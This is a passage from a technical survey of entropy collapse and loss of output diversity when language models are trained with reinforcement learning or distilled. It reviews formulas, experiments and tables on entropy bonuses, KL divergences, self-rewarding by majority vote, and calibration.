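3. The total, 2(1 − p), is at most 2(−log p). Every other option has a −log p at least as large, so their average, which is H, is at least as large too.

The bound matters only at extremely low entropy. A right-or-wrong reward can't produce a gradient longer than 1/2 in this setting, so the bound has no effect until H falls below 1/4. Since H adds up the entropy of every token, the average token entropy in a 1,000-token answer would have to be below 0.00025 for the bound to matter. The lowest values in the previous section's experiments were about 60 times higher. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust each token's score separately. Real networks share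 weights between tokens, which may be why Liu and colleagues saw large gradients in an overtrained model with very low entropy.

### A fitted curve and its ceiling

A widely cited formula treats entropy as a resource that training uses up. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relation

R = −a·e^H + b

where R is the validation score, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants for each model. They used eleven open models from four families, trained with GRPO and two other algorithms and without a KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in that time.

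At zero entropy, e^H equals 1, so the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. The improvement still available at entropy H is a(e^H − 1), which is close to a·H when H is small, so it shrinks almost in proportion to entropy. For example, if a model starts with an entropy of 0.3 and loses 73% of it, 0.081 remains. By the formula, the model has then made 76% of the possible gain, the same share that Cui and colleagues observed.

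The curve, fitted to the first 36 steps, predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. For a given model size, its constants were the same regardless of the training algorithm.

A good fit doesn't prove that entropy limits the score. Without intervention, entropy falls and the score rises until both level off, so plotting one against the other will give a smooth curve whatever the cause. A better test is to hold entropy steady. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* did this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by adding a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy returned to around that level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Accuracy ended higher than in an ordinary GRPO run, where it had risen quickly and then leveled off. With H constant, the formula would have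 predicted no improvement.

The same paper compared entropy with average accuracy on seven benchmarks. If the formula held on every benchmark, each rank correlation would be −1. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, but 0.05 on AIME 2025, 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.63 on an instruction-following test.

### Which updates use up entropy

Cui and colleagues also worked out why entropy falls. Suppose an update changes the tokens' scores by Δz. Each token's probability p then changes by about p(Δz − average Δz). The entropy changes by minus the sum of these changes times log p, which is

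ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

Reinforcement learning changes a token's score in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens do better than expected or unlikely ones do worse, and rises in the opposite cases. The covariance between a token's likelihood and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, because most rewards went to solutions the model already favored.

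This suggests restraining updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, gives the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The second row uses an older remedy, which raises GRPO's cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability. With a higher cap, the probability of rare tokens that led to a success can grow faster.

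| Method | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher cap | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When GRPO's entropy leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. The improvement at 32 billion parameters is large enough to suggest that b − a is a ceiling for one training method, and that the same model can exceed it with another.

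### Experiments that control entropy

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed set of interventions. Training started from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the first experiment varied the number of updates per batch of rollouts. With one update per batch, entropy declined slowly and accuracy rose steadily. With two or four, entropy was close to zero after a small number of steps and accuracy stopped improving consistently.

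Those runs don't isolate the effect of entropy, because the later updates in each batch also learn from rollouts by a slightly outdated model. He and colleagues then repeated one of the four-update runs and changed only one thing, adding an entropy bonus whose weight rose when entropy was below 0.2 and fell when it was above. The run no longer collapsed, and its test accuracy was higher. This is good evidence that the loss of entropy was part of the cause, although entropy remained unstable and they advise against using the method with so many updates.

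A bonus with a fixed weight is hard to set. In an early comparison, a weight of 0.005 kept entropy higher than a weight of 0.001 and gave better accuracy. He and colleagues later tried five weights from another checkpoint:

| Weight of the entropy bonus | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Fell toward zero |
| 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 | Eventually rose sharply, and the model broke down |

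The weight that had worked best before now ruined the run. The weight's effect also depended on the data. At a fixed weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. Results were similarly sensitive to GRPO's cap. Caps of 0.25 and 0.265 improved accuracy over the usual 0.2, but at 0.28, a value recommended in earlier work, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve.

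A model's reasoning can also become formulaic while entropy stays high. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), a higher cap prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall. Early in training the model often used words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but between steps 80 and 200 it settled into rigid templates built on words like "so" and "let". In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. A higher cap alone did not fix the fourth version.

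Han Shen attributes part of this problem to the usual entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over the entire vocabulary, even though almost all of those tokens are useless at any given point. Shen's method leaves the least probable third or quarter of tokens out of the entropy calculation and adjusts the bonus's weight during training.

In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the model trained with GRPO had lost most of its entropy by about step 175, and its score leveled off around the same time. With the ordinary entropy bonus, entropy began to swing widely and the score also leveled off. With Shen's method, entropy stayed stable and the score kept rising. The final difference was modest, with the best checkpoint averaging about 47% over six benchmarks with Shen's method and 45% with GRPO. For a distilled model of the same size, the scores were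 64% and 62%.

Controlling entropy also sped up training on the mathematics model, where Shen's method reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU hours instead of 57. It extended training too, since the method took another 34 hours to reach its own best score.

In a short run, training that loses entropy faster can still give better results. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO for about 100 steps. Going over each batch three times, with a much looser cap, gave 17.7% accuracy, while a single pass kept more entropy but gave 15.4%. The single-update run by He and colleagues also improved more slowly at first and pulled ahead only after many steps.

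### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can wait for entropy to collapse and then restore it, instead of controlling it from the start. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. Avoiding a collapse is particularly important for such an agent because an early choice about what to investigate determines which evidence it can find later.

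A program follows moving averages of the entropy and of the score for correct answers. It intervenes only if entropy has dropped sharply while the score has stayed flat, and only if this holds for several checks in a row. A fall in entropy while the score is still rising may just mean that the model has become confident for good reason. When the program intervenes, it does three things:

1. It restores the model's weights and the optimizer's state from the last checkpoint before the collapse.
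2. It raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005.
3. It lowers the learning rate by a quarter.

In the reported run, the program went back to step 20. The new continuation eventually regained entropy and scored higher on validation questions than the original. The step-20 model could therefore learn more than it had when the original continuation plateaued.

It is less clear which part of the intervention helped, because the only run changed the bonus and the learning rate together. Tai and colleagues did not report restarting from step 20 with the old settings, and such a restart might have turned out better by chance. The score also depends heavily on how many tool rounds are allowed. After the intervention, the agent scored 42.3% with up to 75 rounds and 35.7% with up to 50. The method discards the collapsed model, so it can't show whether that model could have recovered.

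### When the reward is the model's own majority vote

When there are no correct answers to check against, some developers reward rollouts for matching the majority answer, which rewards the model for narrowing its outputs. Once all the rollouts in a group agree, they get the same reward and GRPO makes no update. They may all share the same error, whereas a real checker would reward them all only if they had solved the problem.

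Question 2 in the first section's example, where the base model's most common answer is wrong, shows how this happens. Suppose the vote is large enough that this answer always wins, and each round of training multiplies its odds against the other answers by ten.

| | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that eight rollouts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 30% | 0.2% |
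| After one round | 89% | 6% | 40% |
| After two rounds | 98.8% | 0.7% | 91% |

After two rounds, nine in ten groups provide no signal, and the rest mostly push the model further toward the error. The average reward is almost perfect, so the training curve looks like a success. Extra sampling doesn't help, because a rollout that finds the right answer is outvoted, so training makes it less likely.

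The problem-by-problem results in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* fit this account, since training mostly strengthened the model's initial preference. This kind of training can therefore improve accuracy when the preferred answers are mostly right, but it doesn't reveal which ones are wrong.

Majority voting is awkward for programming because two correct programs can look completely different. Jin and colleagues therefore tested four rewards based on the model's certainty about its own tokens. All four led to collapse. With a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose to 15.2% around step 50 and then fell to 9.3% by step 200. The average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650. When trained using GRPO with real unit tests, the model kept its entropy and most of its response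 length over 100 steps.

### Restarting from a collapsed model

Jin and colleagues tested directly whether their collapsed models could recover. They took checkpoints trained for 50 or 105 steps on each certainty reward and trained them for 40 more steps with ordinary GRPO, using unit tests as the reward. GRPO from the original model reached 15.4% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy each restart reached.

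| Reward that narrowed the model | Restart from step 50 | Restart from step 105 | Entropy at step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.14 |
| Low token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% | 0.13 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% | 0.13 |
| Probability of its own response | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% | 0.08 |

At step 50 the models had not yet fully collapsed, and ordinary GRPO brought all four to within about a point of the original model's result. By step 105, entropy had fallen far below its starting value of about 1.05. Two of the models still came within 1.2 points of that result, and both were improving during the restart. The model with the lowest entropy improved briefly and then got worse.

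Jin and colleagues conclude in their main text that GRPO can't recover the late checkpoints, because the collapse has removed the variation that training needs. Their figures fit this conclusion for only two of the four, the self-certainty model and the one with the lowest entropy. The other two nearly recovered, even though they had slightly less entropy than the self-certainty model. Something besides the amount of entropy must have affected recovery, perhaps which reasoning habits each model had lost. All these models had also learned to write very short responses, so GRPO had to restore long reasoning as well as variety.

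Forty steps is a short time to do that, so the remaining gaps don't prove permanent damage. With 279 test problems, a one-point difference is only about three problems. Models that ordinary RLVR has narrowed differ from certainty-based models, because they have become certain mainly of answers that passed a check. The restarts support stopping certainty-based training early, but they don't identify an entropy level below which recovery is impossible.

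### Long runs that kept improving

The single-update run by He and colleagues continued for 2,700 steps without an entropy bonus. It raised the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from about 44% to 58%. Entropy declined, but slowly enough for the model to keep learning.

Several choices helped keep the rollouts useful. He and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, because in another experiment a temperature of 0.6 gave very low entropy either from the start or within about 100 steps. They removed problems that the starting model always or never solved, and excluded groups of rollouts with identical rewards from each batch. When training had several stages, they also dropped problems the model had always solved in the previous stage. Sampling more rollouts at once made little difference to entropy but improved accuracy.

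They also left out the KL penalty, which other researchers use to preserve an earlier model's variety by penalizing movement away from it. In a test of a second training stage, the penalty pulled the model back toward the original distilled model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved. The penalty can therefore undo what the model learned in the first stage.

Higher entropy from a larger training set doesn't always bring higher accuracy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, smaller training sets led to lower entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000. A large supply of unsolved problems still seems useful in a long run, since accuracy in Chen and colleagues' run stopped rising after a few passes over the same problems.

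ProRL's unusually long run also ended with higher accuracy, and with slightly more token entropy than it started with. But its final answers became much less varied, and by Wu and colleagues' count, both ProRL and the released Skywork-OR1 7B lost more solvable problems than they gained. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep raising single-answer accuracy for thousands of steps while the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts shrinks.

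## What does a student model inherit when it is distilled from a narrowed teacher?

A distilled student usually gains accuracy from its teacher, but its outputs are often less varied than the teacher's. How much variety the student keeps depends on the teacher, the distillation method and the training text. Distillation from a strong teacher can also let a student solve problems it could not solve before, even if the teacher's outputs have narrowed. In a comparison with at most 16 attempts per problem, students distilled from a teacher after reinforcement learning solved more problems than students distilled from the same teacher before reinforcement learning.

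### What the student learns from

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers. At each position, the student is trained only on the token the teacher chose. If the teacher starts by factoring 60% of the time and by substituting 40% of the time, a single answer shows only one of these openings. A developer who can run the teacher can instead train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which show the 60–40 split directly.

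The developer also chooses whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its own. The teacher's text contains complete and mostly good solutions, but the student will face different situations when it writes for itself, including its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point. The student gets feedback on what it does, but little guidance on approaches it never starts.

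### Forward and reverse KL on a teacher with two peaks

Developers compare the two sets of probabilities using forward or reverse KL, the measures from the theorem-proving experiments above. Here p now stands for the teacher's probabilities and π for the student's, so forward KL is Σ p log(p/π) and reverse KL is Σ π log(π/p).

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical. Forward KL is large if the student rarely produces outputs that the teacher often produces, and reverse KL is large if the student often produces outputs that the teacher rarely produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimizes forward KL, using samples from the teacher instead of its full probabilities.

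Suppose a teacher uses methods A and B equally often and almost never writes a faulty mixture of the two. A student too small to reproduce this pattern can only spread its probability evenly over A, B and the mixture, or concentrate on one method.

| | Method A | Faulty mixture | Method B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Even student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
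| Concentrated student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Training with forward KL would produce the even student, which covers both methods but writes a faulty mixture of them a third of the time. Reverse KL would produce the concentrated student, which is almost always right but has nearly lost method B.

A student able to copy the teacher exactly could bring both measures to zero and keep both methods. Even then, reverse KL can be very slow to restore a method that the student hardly ever uses. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, explain this with the gradients. Training pushes a token's score up in proportion to

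p − π for forward KL, and π · (log(p/π) + R) for reverse KL

where R is the current reverse KL. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives one of them only 0.1%, the upward push on that token is 0.499 with forward KL and 0.007 with reverse KL. The factor π makes the second push small, because the student almost never chooses the token.

Their experiments fit this account. They looked at test problems that a student had failed in every attempt but its teacher had sometimes solved. After training with forward KL, students of three sizes solved 46%, 55% and 62% of these problems at least once, compared with 40%, 50% and 59% after reverse KL. But among problems they could already solve some of the time, students did worse on 7% to 17% after forward KL and on 6% to 13% after reverse KL. Most of the results come from a single training run each.

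### How the choice of divergence changes entropy

In October 2026, Zucchet and Linderman, in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved that forward KL leaves a student with at least as much token entropy as its teacher, on average over the training text. The argument starts from the student's token scores z:

1. By the definition of the softmax, log π = z − log Z, where Z is the sum of e^z over all tokens.
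2. The training loss is −Σ p log π, or log Z − Σ p z. If every score grows by a small common factor, the loss changes at a rate of Σ π z − Σ p z. At the end of training no small change lowers the loss, so on average the two sums must be equal.
3. The student's entropy is log Z − Σ π z, which is therefore equal to the training loss. The loss is also the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

Hence

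student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

A student that can't fully match its teacher ends up less certain than the teacher. The same applies to pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning if we treat the source of the text as the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2 models of several sizes and found that the models' entropy closely matched their loss after both stages.

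Even with this guarantee, the student can lose variety it had before distillation. In the same OLMo 2 models, fine-tuning lowered entropy even though it minimizes forward KL, because the fine-tuning text was much more predictable than the pretraining text. Training on a narrowed teacher's text can lower a student's entropy in the same way.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee and usually lowers entropy. To separate its effect from that of the text, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. They used each divergence with both the teacher's text and the student's own. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every combination, and the teacher's size hardly mattered. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of text had only a third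 to a half as much effect as the choice of divergence. So on-policy distillation tends to produce low entropy because developers usually combine it with reverse KL.

The study ran each combination only once and measured token entropy, which can stay high while solutions become more alike. The choice of divergence also matters only when student and teacher differ substantially, because both divergences push the student in nearly the same direction when the models are close.

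Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how much uncertainty a 1.7-billion-parameter student kept after on-policy distillation with reverse KL from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, about the uncertainty of an even choice among three tokens, compared with 6.8% of the student's. Such tokens often mark points where a solution could continue in several valid ways.

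The difference in size could explain part of that gap, but an experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that reverse KL also contributes. They added forward KL, which pushes the student to cover more of the teacher's options, only at positions where the teacher's entropy was above 0.8. Averaged over six mathematics test sets, pass@8 rose by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Single-answer accuracy also rose, by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

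### Learning from one token at a time

Recording the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so one version of on-policy distillation uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student sampled. Training makes that token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. The update is weighted by A = log(p/π), where p is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. On average, this still minimizes reverse KL.

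In August 2026, Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, analyzed why students trained this way gain accuracy but fail to match their teacher's coverage. They showed that a small update on token y changes the student's entropy H by about

ΔH ≈ η · A · D, with D = Σ π² (log π + H) − π_y (log π_y + H)

where η is the step size. D depends only on the student's own probabilities. If the student gives one token 90% and another 10%, D is −0.04 for the common token and 0.36 for the rare one. Making the common token more likely therefore lowers entropy, and making the rare one more likely raises it. This is the same pattern as in reinforcement learning, where entropy falls when training favors tokens that are already likely.

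Yang and colleagues found that most of the entropy loss came from tokens on which teacher and student nearly agreed. Tokens on which they disagreed strongly accounted for some of it. Each update on a token where they nearly agree has little effect and teaches the student very little, but there are so many of these updates that together they remove most of the entropy.

The remedy shrinks only the updates that would lower entropy, multiplying each by |p − π|/(p + π), where p and π are the probabilities the two models give the token. If the student gives a token 50% and the teacher gives it 55%, the weight is 0.05, so almost none of the update remains. If the teacher instead gives it 5%, the weight is 0.82, so most of the update remains. The table shows pass@16 for an 8-billion-parameter student whose teacher was the same model after GRPO on mathematics.

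| Test set | Student before | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | With the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 83.3% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 56.7% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 33.3% | 63.3% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

Ordinary distillation gave the student most of the teacher's advantage, with a shortfall of at most 4.2 points. With a 4-billion-parameter pair, the shortfall was as large as 7.6 points. Each test has only 30 problems, and the results may not all have been scored the same way. The scores in the "Teacher" and "With the new weights" columns are all exact multiples of one thirtieth, but those for ordinary distillation are not. That pattern would be very unlikely if every score were an average over 128 samples per problem, as the paper describes. An improvement from the new weights is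 plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### When a model is its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that receives extra information, such as a correct solution. That information makes the teacher more certain than the student. If the teacher changes along with the student, each round of training starts from a narrower teacher than the last.

Zucchet and Linderman observed this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. It stayed stable with a mixture of the two divergences and a teacher updated slowly, as a moving average of the student's weights.

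A KL penalty, which discourages a model from leaving its starting distribution, may not prevent this kind of collapse. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, built a small example with 100 possible actions, in which two separate blocks of 25 earned a reward. The teacher raised the probability of actions close to a correct one that the student had already found. However strong the KL penalty was, the student collapsed onto the block it had slightly favored at the start. Training with GRPO kept both blocks whenever it included a KL penalty.

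### Variety in the teacher's text

Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers can reduce a student's diversity, even though it is a form of forward KL. With one answer per prompt, the text doesn't show that the teacher could have answered differently. If the student memorizes those answers, its training loss falls close to zero and, by the equality above, so does its entropy on them.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) distilled GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, into ten smaller students by training them on single answers to biomedical questions. The students consistently underestimated how much the teacher's answers varied.

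The largest measured losses come from the Olmo 3 models. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in their answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

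Think's two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's training text came from several sources, including three generations of GPT models, and left out the reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's two teachers provided too narrow a range of answers. Think lost more variety at this stage on easy problems with one dominant method, keeping 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K compared with 54% on geometry problems.

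Instruct's 38% loss reflects a partial recovery, because its fine-tuning began from the already narrowed Think model. Think retained 38% of the base model's variety, and Instruct's further training raised that to 62%. The new data also differed in its sources, tasks and format, so the recovery can't be attributed to the number of teachers alone. Training a collapsed model further may also restore some variety by itself. The study didn't measure how varied the two teachers' answers were, so it can't show how much of Think's narrowness was inherited.

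A more controlled experiment suggests that the arrangement of the training text matters as much as its overall variety. For *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (May 2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues fine-tuned models on two sets of solutions to GSM8K problems. Both sets were half ordinary language and half Python code, but one included both kinds of solution for every problem, while the other included only one kind for each problem.

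When every problem had both prose and code solutions, pass@k stayed nearly stable throughout training, dropping slightly at large k. When each problem had only one kind, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at large k first rose and then fell sharply. The second model had come to put nearly all its probability on either prose or code for each problem.

The difference makes sense because a student that sees only one solution per problem can lower its loss by linking the choice of method to accidental features of the question, such as a name or a phrase. But if the same problem appears equally often with both methods, nothing in the question predicts which comes next. The student then minimizes its loss by giving each method a probability of 50%, which keeps the entropy of that choice at log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

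Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the loss of coverage in an artificial task where the student had to follow a chain of definitions to a target variable. At the first step two chains looked equally promising, and the training solutions continued along the correct one without giving a reason. With these solutions, coverage rose and then fell. It stayed almost perfect when the solutions worked backward from the target, which left nothing to guess. Including a short reason for each choice also prevented the fall, so training text that contains such reasons may preserve coverage even with one solution per problem.

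As in the earlier work on openings, the students could still produce some of the lost solutions. Starting each attempt with one of the student's eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random, raised pass@k for heavily trained students. With 8 to 32 attempts, this method worked better than raising the temperature.

Taking more samples from one teacher doesn't necessarily provide more solution methods. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) drew 16 reasoning chains per question from QwQ-32B and compared them with solutions that a model had written for its own training, using several approaches. The estimated effective number of different texts was 10.95 for the teacher's data and 13.81 for the self-generated data. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the self-generated data also had the higher pass@64. Variety may not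 be the only reason, because the distilled model's rollouts were also wordy and repetitive.

### New solutions from a stronger teacher

Distillation can also increase coverage. Yue and colleagues, whose experiments showed base models overtaking their RL-trained versions, also compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with the version DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts they tested. They conclude that distillation can give the student reasoning patterns it did not have.

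This is compatible with narrow sampling, because coverage measures how many problems a model solves, not how many methods it uses. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time, using four methods, and never solves a second. Its teacher always solves both, using a single method for each. After distillation, the student solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, always using the teacher's method. Average pass@16 rises from 49% to almost 100%, while the number of methods used on the first problem falls from four to one.

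Olmo 3 Think fits this pattern. Its answers were less varied than its base model's, but it solved more program-prediction tasks within 16 attempts. Even so, a higher pass@k curve doesn't prove that the student can still solve everything it could before.

### The same teacher before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct way to test whether a narrowed teacher harms its students is to distill the same teacher before and after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and three smaller Qwen3 students. The table shows averages over eight mathematics test sets for ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Coverage is measured with up to 16 attempts per problem, depending on the test set.

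| Student | Accuracy, teacher before GRPO | Accuracy, teacher after GRPO | Coverage, teacher before GRPO | Coverage, teacher after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19.6% | 27.0% | 32.8% | 44.1% |
| 1.7B | 29.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% | 56.8% |
| 4B | 36.1% | 52.3% | 53.9% | 70.7% |

The GRPO-trained teacher produced students with higher accuracy and coverage at every size. Its students also gained at least as much from extra attempts, as the gap between coverage and accuracy grew from 13 to 17 points for the smallest student and from 17.9 to 18.4 for the largest. Results with forward KL were similar. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a GRPO-trained teacher produced a stronger student than the original teacher did.

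The comparison is better evidence for the value of an accurate teacher than for the effect of a narrow one. GRPO had raised the teacher's accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 15% to about 41%, and a gain that large could hide a considerable loss of variety. Sixteen attempts are also too few to settle what effect the narrowing has, since many RL-trained models fall behind their base models only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

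A better test would compare equally accurate teachers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, compared two GRPO-trained teachers that both averaged about 59% on ten mathematics test sets. One had also learned to keep its reasoning short. They trained a student from each teacher with a method that combines the teacher's probabilities with rewards for correct answers. The ordinary teacher's student reached 59.0%, and the other student reached 56.9%. So a teacher's accuracy doesn't fully determine what its student learns, but the teachers differed in reasoning length, and the experiment did not measure their diversity.

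In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used a teacher that differed from the student only in entropy. The teacher was the student sampled at a temperature of 0.8 whenever the student's entropy was above 0.5, and at 1.2 otherwise. The student's entropy moved toward 0.5 during on-policy distillation, but not during ordinary reinforcement learning. A student can therefore inherit its teacher's level of uncertainty, at least when the two are otherwise identical.

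When the models are less similar, a teacher's entropy can be a poor predictor of its student's diversity. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned for five epochs still had fairly high entropy, but its student's diversity collapsed. None of these experiments compares equally accurate teachers that differ only in the variety of their solutions, so it is still unknown how much a teacher's narrowness alone harms its student.

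## Does the loss of diversity make models overconfident?

When a model's confidence comes from the probability of its output or from agreement among its samples, narrowing makes the model overconfident, mainly on questions it gets wrong. A confidence figure that the model writes after its answer behaves differently. Reasoning models often greatly overstate this figure, but so do the models they started from, and developers can correct it without making the answers more varied.

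### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. A program sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten of them, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

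A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence helps spot errors. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

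A model's confidence can be measured in three ways. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, sometimes adjusted for length. Agreement is the share of samples with the most common final answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as 85%. Narrowing directly raises the first two because it puts more probability on fewer outputs. It affects stated confidence only indirectly, since a model could write "50%" after an answer it gives every time.

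### Agreement before and after narrowing

In the two-question example from the first section, the base model's most common answers have probabilities of 40% and 45%, so agreement over many samples averages 42.5%. The vote is right on one of the two questions, so the base model is underconfident by 7.5 points. After narrowing, agreement rises to 98% on both questions but the vote is still right on only one, so the model is overconfident by 48 points.

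Suppose a system answers only when at least 80% of the samples agree. It would abstain on both questions before narrowing, but afterwards it would answer both and get question 2 wrong. A system that flags answers for human review when the samples disagree would no longer flag that error.

Some systems save computation by stopping once the first few samples match. On question 2, the first four samples all match only 5% of the time with the base model, but with the narrowed model they all give the same wrong answer 92% of the time. On question 1, the same rule saves computation with almost no loss of accuracy, but the system has no way to distinguish the two kinds of question.

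Narrowing can preserve the information in how often a model's samples agree, while making it much harder to recover from a few samples. Suppose two questions have two possible answers each, and the model gives its leading answer a probability of 60% on the first and 90% on the second. If narrowing raises the probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them, these become 98.3% and almost exactly 100%. The order is the same, so a developer with enough samples and a labeled test set could learn how often the answer is correct at each level of agreement. But with only eight samples, the original model's answers are unanimous 2% of the time on the first question and 43% on the second, while the narrowed model's are unanimous 87% of the time on the first and practically always on the second.

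### Base models are often well calibrated

For base models, agreement among sampled answers can be a good guide to accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, with models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

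The explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on a class of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could then reduce the loss by lowering the leading answer's probability whenever it is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment reduces the loss. But to learn the adjustment, a model must be able to predict, before writing its first word, which answers it is likely to give. It can do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when given a problem that takes a page of working.

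Base models that wrote out their reasoning were poorly calibrated in mathematics because they were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Question 1 is an example, and narrowing makes the model's confidence there more accurate. Chat models that wrote out their reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder problems.

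One comparison used versions of a single 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from different stages of training. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and preference optimization doesn't. None of these versions was trained with RLVR.

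### Why a correctness reward favors certainty

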